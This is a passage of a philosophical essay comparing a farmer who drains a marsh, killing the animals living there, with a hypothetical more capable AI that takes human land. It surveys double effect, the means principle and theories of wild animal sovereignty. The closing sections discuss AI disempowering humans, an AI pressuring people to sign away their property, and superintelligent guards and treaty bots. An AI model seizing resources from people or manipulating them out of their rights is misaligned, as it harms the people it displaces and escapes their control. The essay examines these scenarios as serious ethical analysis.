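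The remaining condition of the doctrine of double effect is proportionality, which requires the agent to compare the harm with the benefit. Most people would say that bread for several hundred people justifies draining a marsh, but that more computing does not justify letting a family die. They are probably relying on the belief that a person's death is much worse than a frog's. That belief has to come from a theory of moral status, because the doctrine does not determine how much each victim counts. If the AI's own minds mattered enough, its computing might also meet the condition.

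Most people's approval of displacement probably doesn't rest on the doctrine, since most also accept hunting, which uses the animal as a means. The traditional doctrine was mainly about killing innocent human beings, which it forbade as a means to any end. Someone who applies it to people but not to animals has already decided that people and animals differ in moral status.

Quinn built a similar limit into his own version. McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that Quinn thought using a victim is especially objectionable only if the act would violate one of the victim's rights whatever the agent intended. Without this limit, his account would condemn a court official for summoning a juror, since the summons deliberately involves her and restricts her liberty. On this account, if deer have no right not to be killed, the hunter needs no better justification than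 a developer who destroys their forest. But an AI that used human bodies as material would need a better justification than an AI that built over human land, if people have rights against both acts.

McMahan thinks Quinn's limit is mistaken. He imagines a passer-by who could save an accident victim at a small risk to herself, and is about to do so when she notices his organ donor card. She lets him die so that two of her friends can have his organs. McMahan argues that this is wrong even if the victim had no right to a risky rescue. If he is right, it might be wrong to kill animals in order to use them, even if they have no rights and it would be permissible to kill them as a side effect. That would be a reason to object to hunting, but it wouldn't apply to the frogs, because nobody is using them.

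Quinn's explanation of the doctrine also supports the farmer less than he might expect. Quinn found it offensive that people who use their victims presume the victims are available for their purposes, a presumption that people who harm others as a side effect do not have to make. But he accepted that people who harm others as a side effect may still treat their victims as beings whose deaths do not much matter, and he thought that attitude questionable too. It fairly describes how the farmer thinks about frogs and how an indifferent AI would think about people.

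People's moral judgments may affect how they describe what an agent intended. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a harmful result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a runaway trolley. If a bystander turns it onto another track to save five people and it kills a worker there, most people would call his death a side effect. If she turns it to save a rare wildflower, they may say that she meant to kill him, although his death plays the same part in both plans. Similarly, someone might call the frogs' deaths a side effect and the family's deaths an attack because he has already decided that only the AI did wrong.

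### Whether intentions affect what is permissible

Some philosophers think the doctrine is wrong about people as well. According to Holton, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Thomas Scanlon object to it because they think a person deciding whether an action is permissible should consider the action rather than their own intentions. Suppose the farmer has a neighbour who hates frogs. She drains an identical marsh to kill them, then grows the same wheat. The frogs die in the same way and the same people eat the bread. It would be odd to tell her that she may drain the marsh only if she first stops hating frogs.

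In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon argues that the doctrine confuses two uses of a moral principle. People use principles in advance to decide what to do, and afterwards to judge how well someone else decided. The neighbour's hatred matters to the second use because it shows something ugly about how she decided, but it does not affect whether anyone may drain the marsh. Scanlon thinks that when an intended killing is wrong, it is wrong because the benefit does not justify an exception to the rule against killing.

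The legal philosopher Alec Walen reaches a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Patient-Centered Theories of Deontology* (2021). He considers a bystander who turns a trolley away from five strangers only because her enemy is standing on the side track. Walen argues that the killing is still permissible as a killing, and that she commits a different and lesser wrong by acting on a disrespectful reason.

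FitzPatrick (2003) defends the doctrine in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, arguing that critics misunderstand how intention enters into it. He restates the doctrine using the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it, so that what a person may do no longer depends on facts about her character. A strong intuition also supports him, because many people find it hard to explain what is wrong with terrorism without mentioning what terrorists are trying to do.

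The farmer and the indifferent AI are in the same position whichever side of this debate is right. If intentions matter, theirs are equally innocent. If Scanlon is right, innocent intentions cannot make either act permissible, and both have to show that the benefit justifies the deaths.

### Harm that is foreseen, repeated and avoidable

A farmer who drains his first marsh may not know that this will kill the frogs. A drainage company that has done the same work for thirty years does know, so it seems strained to call the deaths it keeps causing incidental.

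However, being certain that a side effect will happen does not make it a goal. A commuter knows that every journey wears down her tyres, but she does not drive in order to wear them down. Aquinas's followers hold that a person can be sure of killing an attacker and still intend only to stop him. Repeating the harm does not make it a goal either, because the company would still be glad to find the next marsh empty of animals.

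Repetition does weaken the company's excuse for not avoiding the harm. Under one traditional statement of the doctrine, an agent who could achieve the good effect without the bad one must do so. After thirty years, the company has had time to learn which ditches strand tadpoles, to work outside the breeding season, to dig new ponds before draining the old ones, and perhaps to find a drier field. If it has never tried any of this, the deaths are still unintended, but the company cannot defend them as an unavoidable result of growing food.

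This condition can be demanding. Under the rules of war published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, an army must take constant care to spare civilians, warn them of attacks where possible and move those under its control away from military targets. Queensland's rule that a koala must leave its tree before felling begins is a modest version of the same idea. Officials who grant clearing permits without estimating how many animals will die can hardly have kept the number as low as possible. Much ordinary land clearing therefore fails the doctrine of double effect, even though nobody intends the harm.

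An indifferent AI would fail in the same way. It would not look for an empty desert to build in, just as Hawking's engineer does not look for a valley with fewer anthills. A very capable AI would also have more alternatives than a poor farmer who needs a field this year. It could build elsewhere, give the family decades of warning or prepare another farm for them, so failing to do so would be harder to excuse. A rich company that clears forest when it could use abandoned farmland is harder to excuse than the farmer for much the same reason.

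An AI would meet this condition if it had considered every alternative and moved as many people as it could, but still wanted the valley. A farmer who had taken equal care over the frogs would meet it too. Both would then have to defend the remaining deaths as proportionate.

### Whether taking what others live on is a way of using them

The family might answer that the harm to them is more than a side effect, because the AI is taking their land. The AI doesn't need the family to build its computing halls, but it does need their farm.

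This reply draws on the means principle, which holds that it is especially hard to justify harming people by using them. Philosophers disagree about what counts as using someone. Victor Tadros thinks it depends on the agent's intentions. He claims that a person who violates the principle forces his victims to adopt his goals. Steinhoff (2018) disputes this account in *Wild Goose Chase*. On Tadros's account, the AI does not use the family, because they have no role in its plans.

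Jonathan Quong's version of the means principle covers property as well as bodies, and ignores intentions. As *The Scope of the Means Principle* reports, Quong asks whether the act could succeed if the victim and everything that rightfully belongs to the victim were absent. If it could not, the agent is using the victim. He supports this with two cases. In the first, Albert outswims Betty to a piece of driftwood that can hold only one of them, and she drowns. In the second, Albert pulls off the life jacket that Betty bought with her fair share of resources, and she drowns. Taking the life jacket seems much worse, and Quong thinks it is wrong in the same way as pushing someone in front of a trolley to save others.

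By this test, the AI uses the family if the farm rightfully belongs to them, and the farmer likewise uses the frogs if the marsh is rightfully theirs. If the marsh belongs only to him, he is like the swimmer who reaches the driftwood first, or perhaps like someone who already owned it.

*Transcending the Means Principle* (Walen, 2014) offers a theory of why ownership should matter so much, based on the burden that one person's claim places on others. Suppose the AI owns a desert, and waste heat from its computing halls there would kill a family nearby. Their claim not to be killed would restrict what the AI may do with its own land, which could leave everyone who needs the computing worse off than if the family had not been there. Walen argues that claims that restrict others in this way must therefore be weaker. If the AI instead wants the family's own farm, their refusal takes away nothing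 the AI was already free to use.

Walen first tested whether a harm was permissible by considering what the agent could do if the victim were absent. *The Restricting Claims Principle Revisited* (Walen 2016) replaces this test with whether the agent needs to use something that belongs to the victim. It also gives people a claim, like a property right, to the space they occupy. For example, a rescuer may not drive over a man trapped in the road to reach five others, because she would need the ground he is lying on. Even tenants with no title to the farm might therefore have a claim against an AI that tried to build where they were standing.

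The strength of a property claim depends on what the owner would lose. In one of Walen's cases, a doctor could save five patients with a drug that belongs to Bryson, who needs all of it to stay alive. Walen thinks the doctor may not take the drug, just as she may not push Bryson in front of a trolley. But if Bryson owned a tool he could easily spare, she could use it to save the five. The family's claim to the river is like Bryson's claim to the drug, because they will die without the water. If the frogs have any claim to their pools, it is equally strong in this respect, since they cannot breed anywhere else.

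Letting property affect whom one may kill faces objections. *The Scope of the Means Principle* imagines a trolley heading for fifteen people. A bystander can use Barry's wrench to turn it towards Barry, or a branch that nobody owns to turn it towards three other people. On Quong's view, using the wrench would be using Barry, so if the bystander saves the fifteen, she must kill the three rather than Barry. This is very hard to accept. Walen can avoid this conclusion because Barry does not need the wrench to stay alive, and Walen's version would still protect the family's water.

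The paper also questions whether ownership can be settled before asking who may harm whom. If owning things gives people more protection from being killed, others can legitimately complain about a system that gives owners this protection at their expense. The paper is about human beings, but if frogs have moral claims, a similar complaint applies to the farmer's title to the marsh. Human law gave him the land without considering what the frogs would lose, so his deed alone cannot show that he took nothing that belonged to them.

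## Whether wild animals have a right to their territory

A skilled farmer may not seize an incompetent neighbour's fields, however much more wheat he would grow on them. If the marsh belonged to the voles, herons and frogs in the same way, its value as wheat land would not have entitled anyone to drain it. Several political philosophers argue that wild animals can have a right to the land they live on. The idea sounds strange because animals have no deeds or laws, but most people accept that a human community can have such a right without holding a deed.

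The best-known version is wild animal sovereignty, the proposal that wild animal communities have a collective right to their territory and to run their own lives on it. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka of Queen's University in Canada put it forward in their book *Zoopolis* (2011).

### Citizens, denizens and sovereigns

Donaldson and Kymlicka hold that humans may never harm or kill an animal for their own benefit. That rule already condemns crushing water voles with an excavator. It does less to stop a builder who traps every vole unharmed and releases it beside a river where other voles live. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, add further rights that depend on how a group of animals is related to human society:

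- Domesticated animals, such as dogs and cows, are citizens. Humans brought them into human society, which therefore owes them a share of its benefits, including health care.
- Wild animals that live apart from people are sovereign on their own territory.
- Pigeons, rats, squirrels and other wild animals that live among people are denizens. They have a right to stay, but they are not part of human society and have fewer claims on it.

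The model is how states treat different groups of people. A state owes its citizens schools and hospitals, and it owes foreign countries respect for their borders. In GBS Schweiz's interview *Will Kymlicka on Animal Denizens and Foreigners in the Wilderness*, Kymlicka compares denizens to migrant workers and the Amish, who live in a country without taking a full part in its common life. If a sparrow in his back yard were a citizen, he would have to protect her from hawks, which would mean putting her in a cage. He thinks she is better off free, even with the hawks around.

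### What sovereignty is for

Donaldson and Kymlicka regard sovereignty as a tool for preventing the conquest, colonisation and displacement of anyone whose way of life depends on a particular place. They therefore don't think a community has to earn it by having a government. Many wild animals depend on a place more than people do. For example, a hogfish on the Belize barrier reef gains nothing from being free to go elsewhere, because it can live almost nowhere else.

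The sovereign unit is therefore a whole habitat, such as a reef or a watershed, with all the species in it. Lions prey on gazelles, but ploughing the savanna harms both.

*Zoopolis* also requires sovereign communities to be competent, meaning that they can respond to the challenges they face and give their members a setting in which to "grow and flourish". Wild animals do not need political institutions for this. Wildebeest know when to follow the rains, and flying squirrels nest together in large enough numbers to keep warm. Donaldson and Kymlicka take such abilities as evidence that wild animals can manage without human help. They also infer that wild animals prefer to live this way, because most of them avoid people.

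The practical demands are severe. Humans may not build new settlements, roads or mines in wild territory, and the human population may grow only as far as already developed land can support it. Humans must stop pollution from crossing into wild territory, including emissions that change its climate, and must compensate wild communities for the harm humans still cause. Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, is certain that people will go on building roads and enlarging cities regardless. He may well be right, but that would not show that they are entitled to do so.

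The demands apply far more to new expansion than to past expansion. For example, a family may keep farming a marsh their ancestors drained three centuries ago, but their neighbour may not drain another one.

Sovereignty allows outsiders to help if a catastrophe has struck, the help supports the community's independence, and the animals do not reject it. Vaccinating a population against a new disease that threatens to wipe it out would qualify. Making a noise to distract a predator that is about to strike would also qualify, since this does not change how the animals live. Feeding a whole species every winter would not qualify. Kymlicka expects that its numbers would grow until other species needed protection from it, and that people would end up managing the wilderness as a zoo.

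### Land that supposedly belonged to nobody

European colonists often claimed that the land they took was *terra nullius*, or land belonging to nobody. According to a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Colonial Animality*, English colonists in America needed one justification for taking the land and another for clearing out its inhabitants, "much as they killed wolves and cleared forests". Locke's comparison of an American acre with a Devonshire one is part of this history. Kymlicka says that people still treat wild animals' land as *terra nullius*, which they can occupy or pollute without having to justify themselves.

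Donaldson and Kymlicka draw a more specific lesson from colonisation, which is that inhabitants need a right to their place that comes before any weighing of interests. Defenders of European settlement often appealed to a universal right to move about the earth and use it. Under that principle, the interests of the people already there had some weight, but so did the settlers' interest in the same land, and the settlers thought little of the way of life they were disrupting. Powerful newcomers who weigh the interests themselves usually decide against the inhabitants.

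This is a strong objection to letting the farmer judge whether wheat is a better use of the marsh than frogs, but it does not yet prove that the frogs have a right to the marsh. One could say that the colonists' mistake was to treat people like wolves, and that it shows nothing about how to treat wolves. To answer this, Donaldson and Kymlicka have to rely on their account of what sovereignty is for. Wolves need sovereignty for the same reason people do if its purpose is to protect those who depend on a place from losing it, but they have much less use for it if its purpose is to let people live under laws they have made.

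### Whether animals that fail to protect their young are competent

Horta, a Spanish philosopher, thinks that most wild animals fail the competence test. Like Ng, he starts from how many die soon after birth. A frog population may last for centuries, but he thinks that only the welfare of individuals matters morally. If a human state lost most of its children, other countries would call it a failed state and try to help. Horta would therefore allow people to reorganise nature on a large scale once they know how to do so without making things worse.

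Mammals, which look after their young, do better than frogs but still lose many to predators. Cormier and Rossi, in *The Problem of Predation in Zoopolis*, cite an estimate that predators in the Serengeti kill between 51% and 82% of the 73,000 to 86,000 Thomson's gazelles that join the population each year. At Gombe in Tanzania, chimpanzees kill between 15% and 35% of the red colobus monkeys each year. Cormier and Rossi consider this a permanent catastrophe. They argue that a human community would not count as competent if it could not protect its members from something comparable, such as a long attempt at genocide, and they see no reason to hold animals on the savanna to a lower standard.

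Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that all societies fail some test of competence. Murder is almost a hundred times as common in some Latin American and African countries as in some East Asian ones, but Japan may not take over Honduras to make it safer. They add that human societies do badly at living within their means, which is a different test. The political philosopher John Rawls held that a society may not recklessly use up its own resources and then claim its neighbour's. Wild animals rarely do this. They leave "as good and enough" for others, which was Locke's condition for taking land.

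Cormier and Rossi answer that the difference in degree matters, and that Honduras can become safer whereas gazelles cannot change how lions behave. This seems right but incomplete. Kymlicka has also conceded part of the objection. He told GBS Schweiz that species with huge broods, such as frogs, are something like chronically failed states, and that the case in principle for their sovereignty is weak. He would still leave frogs alone, because fish, birds and mammals depend on eating the tadpoles. Much of the protection for the frogs in the marsh would then depend on the needs of their predators, such as herons.

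This dispute matters less for displacement than it first appears, because it is about whether outsiders may enter a territory to help its inhabitants, and the farmer drained the marsh for his own benefit. When a human state fails, its neighbours may have good reason to send doctors or even troops, but they may not clear out the inhabitants and plant wheat. Horta himself makes this distinction when he objects to comparing aid for wild animals with the Nazi invasion of Poland, on the grounds that the Nazis invaded for their own benefit.

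To defend the farmer by citing the animals' incompetence, someone would have to think, as Tomasik does, that habitat loss generally reduces suffering. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that animals that already exist are not better off being killed by a bulldozer.

Cormier and Rossi also question whether gazelles gain from sharing a sovereign community with the lions that kill them. Gazelles cannot try to secede, as human victims could, but people might one day separate them from the lions and feed the lions artificial meat. Cormier and Rossi do not recommend trying this now, because nobody knows how to do it without causing greater harm. They agree with Donaldson and Kymlicka that people should mostly leave wild animals alone, but their reason is human ignorance, which might not last.

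### Communities and individuals

Cochrane (2013), in *Cosmozoopolis*, doubts that the savanna contains any community that could hold a right to territory. The cheetah and the gazelle it hunts have opposed interests, and it is hard to say what "affairs" they share with each other, let alone with vultures and locusts. He also thinks that sovereignty would involve people more deeply in the lives of wild animals than its supporters admit. Chimpanzees sometimes kill neighbouring chimpanzees and take their land, and species regularly spread from one region into another. If these are invasions of one sovereign community by another, humans might have to defend the victims.

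Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that human states also contain people who compete, dislike each other or never meet. They assign sovereignty to whole habitats, so on their view a war between chimpanzees in the same forest is not an invasion. Their reply works less well for a species that spreads from one habitat to another.

Cochrane instead bases animals' rights on the interests of individuals. He thinks every sentient animal has a right to live somewhere safe and secure. That may be a house for a pet dog, and a forest or a tract of wilderness for other animals. But what this right requires in each case depends on weighing all the interests involved, including human ones.

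Donaldson and Kymlicka call this a "woefully inadequate safeguard". They are slightly unfair to Cochrane. They suggest that he would respect animals' interests only where doing so was not "particularly onerous", but he used those words about treating sick wild animals, not about taking their land. Their main worry is still a good one. If the marsh animals' right to a home is just one item in the farmer's calculation, enough wheat can outweigh it. A right to territory defeats the better-use argument only if it limits what such calculations can justify.

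In *Against Wild Animal Sovereignty* (2015), the German political philosopher Bernd Ladwig makes a related objection, asking which of an animal's interests sovereignty would serve. People want to govern themselves partly because they want a say in the rules they live under. Most wild animals have no such interest. They need a habitat and freedom from human interference, and individual rights could secure both.

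Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that an interest in self-determination is easier to attribute to social animals with few young than to other species. But they argue that animals can maintain a habitat only together. Vultures and hyenas clear away carcasses that would spread disease, while elephants and crocodiles clear vegetation, which lets other animals move and feed.

This does not seem to follow, because individuals may have rights to things they can only enjoy together. For example, each resident of a city may have a right to clean air, although nobody can have it alone. Ladwig therefore has the stronger argument about frogs. Sovereignty makes more sense for elephants, whose groups depend on what older members know and may break up when hunters kill those members.

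### Rival proposals

Political philosophers had considered territory for some animals before *Zoopolis*. In *Simian Sovereignty* (1997), Robert Goodin, Carole Pateman and Roy Pateman proposed a form of sovereignty for the great apes. They based their case on how closely apes resemble humans, including in their social lives, and drew on arrangements such as United Nations trust territories, where an outside authority governs on the inhabitants' behalf. Their argument leaves out nearly all the animals that people displace.

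The Australian philosopher John Hadley suggested in 2005 that wild animals should have property rights in their habitats. Frogs living in a marsh, for example, could not sell it, but they would have a right to go on using what they need there. A human guardian would represent them, and a landowner would have to negotiate with the guardian before changing the land. The animals' right could exist alongside the landowner's, much as a neighbour may have a right of way across a field that someone else owns.

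Steve Cooke, a British political theorist, argued in *Animal Kingdoms* (2017) that wild animals have habitat rights because each animal has an interest in the place it needs to live. His argument does not depend on treating animals as a nation.

In *Wild Animal Protectorates*, Hooley (2022) argues that the sovereignty model fits wild animals' interests poorly and stretches the concept of sovereignty beyond recognition. His main objection is that the model obscures what human states must do to stop their own citizens from harming wild animals. He proposes protectorates instead, like small states that a stronger state protects.

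| Proposal | Who holds the right | What grounds it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal sovereignty (Donaldson and Kymlicka) | All the wild animals of a habitat together | Their dependence on the place | Human states and international law |
| Great ape sovereignty (Goodin, Pateman and Pateman) | Communities of great apes | Their likeness to humans | Human trustees |
| Animal property (Hadley) | The animals that use the land | Their need for what it provides | Guardians, with the courts behind them |
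| Habitat rights (Cooke) | Individual animals | Their interest in a place to live | The state that governs the land |
| Protectorates (Hooley) | Wild animals in a protected territory | Their interests and their exposure to human harm | A protecting state, mainly against its own citizens |

Humans do the enforcing in every row, and Hooley is the most open about this. An invaded human nation can fight or appeal for allies, but a reef can do neither, so its sovereignty depends entirely on the restraint of the people around it. This does not show that the reef's inhabitants have no rights, since a baby cannot enforce its rights either.

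### A road across a migration route

The theories give different answers when people want something important from the land. Suppose a government plans to build a road from a copper mine to a port. The road would cross an uninhabited plain where 20,000 wildebeest migrate twice a year between wet-season and dry-season pastures. The present route around the plain takes nine hours, and the new one would take five. With ordinary traffic, lorries would kill about 300 wildebeest a year. A fence would prevent those deaths, but it would cut the herd off from its dry-season grass, and most of the animals would starve. This example is invented, but herds do keep to regular routes, and Hadley points out that governments already rely on such patterns in conservation policy.

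**Wild animal sovereignty.** Under the theory in *Zoopolis*, the government may not build the road, however many hours it would save the lorries. The plain belongs to the wildebeest and the other animals there, and a country may not build across its neighbour's land to make copper cheaper.

**Animal property.** Under Hadley's theory, the wildebeest would have a guardian, who would start by asking whether they could keep using both pastures. The government might offer to build wide underpasses, or to close the road during the weeks when the herd crosses. The road could go ahead if the guardian was satisfied that these measures would work, but the guardian should refuse if the only workable design was a fenced road.

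**Individual interests.** On Cochrane's approach, lawmakers would have to weigh each wildebeest's interest in a safe place to live against the interests of the people who want the road. Saving a lorry driver four hours would probably not justify 300 wildebeest deaths a year. But suppose 5,000 people live near the mine, and the road would get them to the port's hospital in time to save 20 lives a year. Whether that would justify the deaths depends on how much a wildebeest's life counts compared with a person's, so this approach raises the question of moral status again.

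The hospital also makes the first answer harder to accept. A country may refuse to let foreign mining companies cross its land, but most people would think it wrong to refuse ambulances. Defenders of sovereignty could allow limited passage in emergencies, as human states do by agreement. But the wildebeest could not agree to it, so someone would have to decide for them, and the theory would then look more like Hadley's. His proposal handles the case best, as long as the guardian is independent of the government that wants the road.

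### Indigenous criticism and shared land

Some Indigenous thinkers object to the concept of sovereignty itself. The Mohawk political scientist Taiaiake Alfred argued in 1999 that it carries a European idea of exclusive and coercive authority, and that this idea fits badly with Indigenous ways of relating to land. European states used the idea to dispossess Indigenous peoples, so it is an awkward basis for protecting animals from dispossession.

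Governments that set land aside for wild animals may also displace the people who live there. In *Animals and the Right to Politics with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka* (Hirtenfelder, 2026), Kymlicka notes that governments created many national parks by driving Indigenous peoples out. He says that an early Canadian animal rights campaign, against seal hunting, damaged relations with Indigenous peoples because the campaigners had not thought about Indigenous rights. But he says the idea that animals have a right to politics, which surprises most Western philosophers, is self-evident in many Indigenous traditions.

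Donaldson and Kymlicka now write about self-government and a right to place rather than "sovereignty". In an interview by Meijer in *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson says that word was perhaps unhelpful because some readers took it as a defence of the existing nation state. She and Kymlicka still argue that wild communities need protection from invasion and colonisation.

Donaldson and Kymlicka have also strengthened their account of how animals govern themselves. *Political Animals* describes a troop of olive baboons whose dominant males died of tuberculosis. The survivors, led by adult females, became more peaceful. Young males who later joined from other troops learned the new customs, which lasted after all the original survivors had died. This is good evidence that some animals have a shared way of life that outsiders could destroy even if every individual survived, though it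 would be hard to find anything similar among frogs.

The larger change concerns land that several groups use. In *Scale Political*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2026) distinguish political communities whose members share a society, with its rules and benefits, from those whose members share only a place. A person or an animal can belong to both kinds, so no single group needs complete authority over a territory.

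Two Indigenous treaties from eastern North America serve as models. In the Dish With One Spoon, the Haudenosaunee and Anishinaabe peoples agreed to share the land around the Great Lakes as if eating from one dish, leaving enough for everyone else. The Two Row Wampum, which the Haudenosaunee made with Dutch settlers in 1613, is named after a belt with two purple rows. The rows represent a ship and a canoe travelling down the same river, with neither crew trying to steer the other's vessel. The Indigenous peoples of the region regard animals as nations too, and as parties to the treaties.

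Kymlicka tells Hirtenfelder that members of a society have "steering rights", which allow them alone to decide how it runs, and that outsiders have "safeguard rights" against wrongful harm from its decisions. He rejects giving everyone affected a vote, partly because animals would lose whenever enough people wanted their land.

Donaldson also discusses a real case much like the road, a high-speed railway that Canada plans to build between Toronto and Quebec City. It will cross the Frontenac Arch, a rocky ridge that connects the northern wilderness with the Adirondack mountains. Birds, mammals, reptiles and amphibians travel along the Arch from north to south, and more of them will need it as the climate warms. Donaldson wants the animals' need to cross the line to shape the plans from the beginning, for instance through tunnels and overpasses, and she would shift some power over the project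 from the national government to those who share the Arch. She does not conclude that Canada must abandon the line.

This is much closer to what Hadley's guardian would ask for than to the ban on new roads in *Zoopolis*, mainly because people already live along the Arch. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that humans should withdraw many of their territorial claims in places still remote from human settlement. They also want people to enlarge and connect these places, partly as restitution for past injustice.

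The farmer's marsh lies among other farms, so it is more like the Arch than a remote wilderness. On the later theory, he and the animals share it, and his deed does not settle what he may do there. He could probably cut some of the reeds, graze cattle on the drier ground and perhaps plough a corner of it. But under this theory the value of his wheat would not give him the right to drain all forty hectares, because the animals could no longer live there.

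## What territorial claims humans could make against a more capable AI

The family on the farm could answer the AI much as Donaldson and Kymlicka answer the farmer. The family could argue that they depend on the land and were living there when the AI arrived, so having a better use for it does not entitle the AI to take it. If that argument works, it protects the farm, but it is less clear that it would give the family any say over an empty desert or another galaxy.

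### Occupied land and unclaimed resources

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* distinguishes two fears about AI that people often conflate. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that AI systems will become so powerful that their values, rather than human ones, determine what happens to the rest of the universe. Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, would do both.

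Carlsmith isolates the fear about values by imagining a human sect that appeared in the 1960s. Its members are kind and never break the law, but they spend their spare money on making paperclips, which they store in boxes in their garages. They are also cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else, so within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps a home and land that are ample by today's standards, but most of the resources of the future become paperclips.

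Carlsmith thinks turning nearly all of the roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but not an act of aggression. People may use force against a burglar who is trying to kill them, but not against a neighbour who grows rich honestly and has a dull hobby. He compares the competition for galaxies to two countries racing to settle uninhabited land, and says it matters a great deal that the land really is uninhabited. He adds that distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense.

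*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more possessive, treating a good part of the reachable universe as humanity's to take because no other known intelligent being is there to claim it. It regards being left with a tiny sliver as a loss that would limit how long people and civilisations could last. It may well be a loss, but humanity's claim to own this territory is weak, because nobody has ever visited these galaxies or depended on them. An AI that got there first would displace no one.

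The farmer drained a marsh where voles and herons already lived. If he had sown wheat on a new volcanic island before any animal reached it, he would only have got there first, but almost all land that can grow wheat already has animals living on it. A right modelled on the theories of animal territory would therefore protect what people now occupy and leave the AI free to use the rest of the universe.

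Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have rights to their "territory", as an example of how hard it is to decide when something becomes someone's. He leaves the question open and does not say whether the farmer crossed a boundary. His distinction between crossing a boundary and competing for something unclaimed cannot settle the question, because applying it requires knowing who already has a right to what. If the frogs had no right to the marsh, it counted as unclaimed and the farmer was merely competing for it. An AI that recognised no human right to the farm could likewise say it was merely competing with the family for the land.

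It is also hard to say where human territory ends. Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI could collect most of the rest without taking anything from anyone. But if it put its collectors between Earth and the Sun, people would freeze even though it had never touched their land. A useful territorial right would have to cover the sunlight and river water a place depends on, as well as the ground.

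Even fair competition can be fatal. Carlsmith notes that many human and animal lineages have died out for lack of land, and that all sentient beings could lose their property or be outcompeted through legal steps. Competition for empty space could also make existing borders unsafe. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf one without it. Attacking the weaker society might be too difficult at first, but would become easy once the stronger one had grown enough. They conclude that existing territorial and property arrangements "do not offer a stable framework".

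### What each kind of claim would secure

The proposals for animal territory suggest four forms that a human claim could take.

| Form of claim | What people would keep | What they could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Their land and their own laws | Nearly everything outside their borders |
| Property | Whatever they own | Anything they sell or sign away |
| Habitat guarantee | Somewhere to live well | The place where they live now |
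| Protectorate | Their land and some self-government | Their independence from the protector |

Sovereignty would give the family the most control. Under the rules in *Zoopolis*, the AI could not build on human land and would have to pay for any harm its waste heat did across the border. But those rules are lenient about old expansion, so they might let an AI keep a farm it took three centuries ago.

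Property is more familiar and can include shares in companies as well as land, but owners can give it up. *On owning galaxies* argues that a vastly superhuman AI could surely find some legally binding way to get people to sign everything away, even if it respected property in name. Hadley's proposal for animals avoids this problem by ruling out sales and appointing a guardian. The family might need the same arrangement, though many people would find it humiliating to need a guardian's approval to sell their own farm.

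A habitat guarantee would oblige the AI to leave people somewhere they could live well, but not necessarily where they live now. The AI could take a family's farm if it built a better valley and moved them there, as a careful builder traps voles and releases them by another river. This might satisfy someone who only wants good soil, but not someone whose parents are buried on the farm.

Under a protectorate, the family would depend on the stronger party for its safety. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar arrangement for future settlers in space. Every spacecraft that leaves to settle another star would carry a superintelligent AI guard. The guard would stay more powerful than everyone in the colony, enforce property rights and prevent a few terrible acts, such as creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would otherwise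 let the inhabitants govern themselves.

Such a guard could protect the family from every AI except itself. Forethought admits that identical guards might all share one bug, and would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only their narrow code. Bostrom and Shulman discuss how two parties that distrust each other might get such a guarantee from a "treaty bot", an AI built to enforce an agreement. They could build it together, or the less sophisticated party could design it and the more sophisticated one inspect it, so that the weaker side need not fear a hidden trick. This would work only if people could still design an AI good enough for the job, whereas frogs could never have designed a guard against the farmer.

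### Sharing what nobody holds yet

If borders alone cannot keep people safe, people may also want a share of unoccupied resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain that an impartial division might leave humans very little, because digital minds could be "super-beneficiaries" that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

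Digital minds could ruin humans without attacking them. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly, so the equal payments would soon fall below what a human needs to survive, and digital minds would have most of the votes. If the government instead paid for whatever produced the most benefit, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

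Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who only adds up welfare would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. People might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything themselves, because advanced AI would make the total so much larger. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum shares for humans, and consider the case for the larger ones weaker:

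- a fantastically good life for everybody
- at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person
- a significant fraction, such as 10%, for humanity as a whole

A quadrillionth of twenty billion galaxies, with a hundred billion stars in each, is about two million stars. If each of eight billion people had a share that size, together they would have only 0.0008% of the total.

The compromise depends on this enormous growth. If the farmer had left the animals 0.01% of the marsh, they would have had forty square metres, which might be enough for a few frogs but not for a heron, and draining the rest would not have created new marshes elsewhere. The AI has a much easier choice than the farmer because it could leave the whole Earth alone and give up almost nothing.

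A share also doesn't include a right to any particular territory, so the AI could give the family two million stars and still take the farm. Shulman and Bostrom compare protecting humans to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. The rhino example is not reassuring, because people began to protect rhinos only after shooting most of them.

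Some recent writing tries to turn such shares into legal claims. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, has an epilogue in which people hold tradable claims to space. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich would buy up the poor's galaxies, making inequality permanent. It compares the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control. It proposes making the claims impossible to sell, or allocating only the nearest thousand light-years now and the rest later.

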